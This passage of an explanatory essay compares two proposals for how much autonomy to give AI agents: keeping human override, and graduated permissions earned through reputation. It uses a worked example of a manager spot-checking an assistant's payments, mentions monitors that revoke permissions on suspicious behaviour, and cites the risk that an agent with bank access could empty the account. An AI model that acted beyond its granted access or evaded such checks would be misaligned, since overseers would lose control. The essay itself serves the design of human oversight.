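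Mitchell and colleagues reviewed research, product marketing and news reports, and considered how greater autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. Some benefits grow with autonomy, since a more independent agent can help with more tasks, but the risks to safety, privacy and security grow too. For example, an agent given access to a bank account to buy things could also empty the account. They add that people are more likely to trust a system wrongly when it is usually right. They also describe a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America, and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

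This shows that risk increases with autonomy, but not how fast it increases or whether it always outweighs the benefit. Mitchell and colleagues say they found no clear benefit from full autonomy. Their analysis lists benefits that grow with autonomy, so the claim is convincing only if a semi-autonomous agent can provide nearly all of them. They acknowledge that some people want fully autonomous systems in order to understand human intelligence or to counteract human error, and that others expect artificial general intelligence to be fully autonomous and to help with problems such as climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even over such a system.

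Their argument is strongest for very large losses. The number of correct payments the manager needs to see before she can stop checking is three times the possible loss divided by the cost of a check. If a wrong payment could cost $5 million, she would need 7.5 million correct ones. No company will collect that many from one version of an assistant, so she would have to keep approving such payments or prevent the assistant from sending them.

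### Extending permission as trust grows

Tomašev and colleagues would let an agent earn more freedom. A agent that is trusted little would have mandatory oversight and a cap on the value of its transactions, while one with a good reputation would work with minimal intervention. They define reputation as a public record of what an agent has done, and trust as each delegator's own judgement of whether it will do a particular task as intended. An agent could therefore have an excellent reputation and still not be trusted with a critical task. A company could use this approach to raise an assistant's allowed level of autonomy gradually, based on evidence from its work.

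Permission would also depend on the stakes. For routine, reversible tasks, an agent could have standing permission. For tasks in areas such as healthcare or critical infrastructure, it would get access only when needed and only until the task ended, with human approval where appropriate. If the agent's reputation suddenly fell or a monitor detected suspicious behaviour, the system would automatically cancel its permissions, along with any it had passed to other agents.

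Graduated authority overlaps with the position of Mitchell and colleagues, who also accept semi-autonomous agents. Tomašev and colleagues say that people may never choose to let fully autonomous agents make moral decisions. The main difference is that under graduated authority a good record can justify removing most human checks, whereas Mitchell and colleagues would keep the ability to override an agent however well it has done.

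Both positions need evidence other than the agent's own confidence. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes, as a design principle, that an organisation decide how much authority to give an AI system mainly from externally validated evidence and the risk involved, not from the system's reported confidence. The assistant can still ask more often than the manager requires when it is uncertain, but it shouldn't ask less often because it is confident.

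Automatic cancellation also works only if somebody is still checking. Suppose the manager stops reviewing every payment and instead checks one in 20 at random, which costs an average of 10 cents per payment. If an update then makes the assistant less reliable, she will catch the first wrong payment after about 19 others have gone through, at a cost of $95,000. She would find out sooner if suppliers complained, or if she checked every payment for a while after each update.
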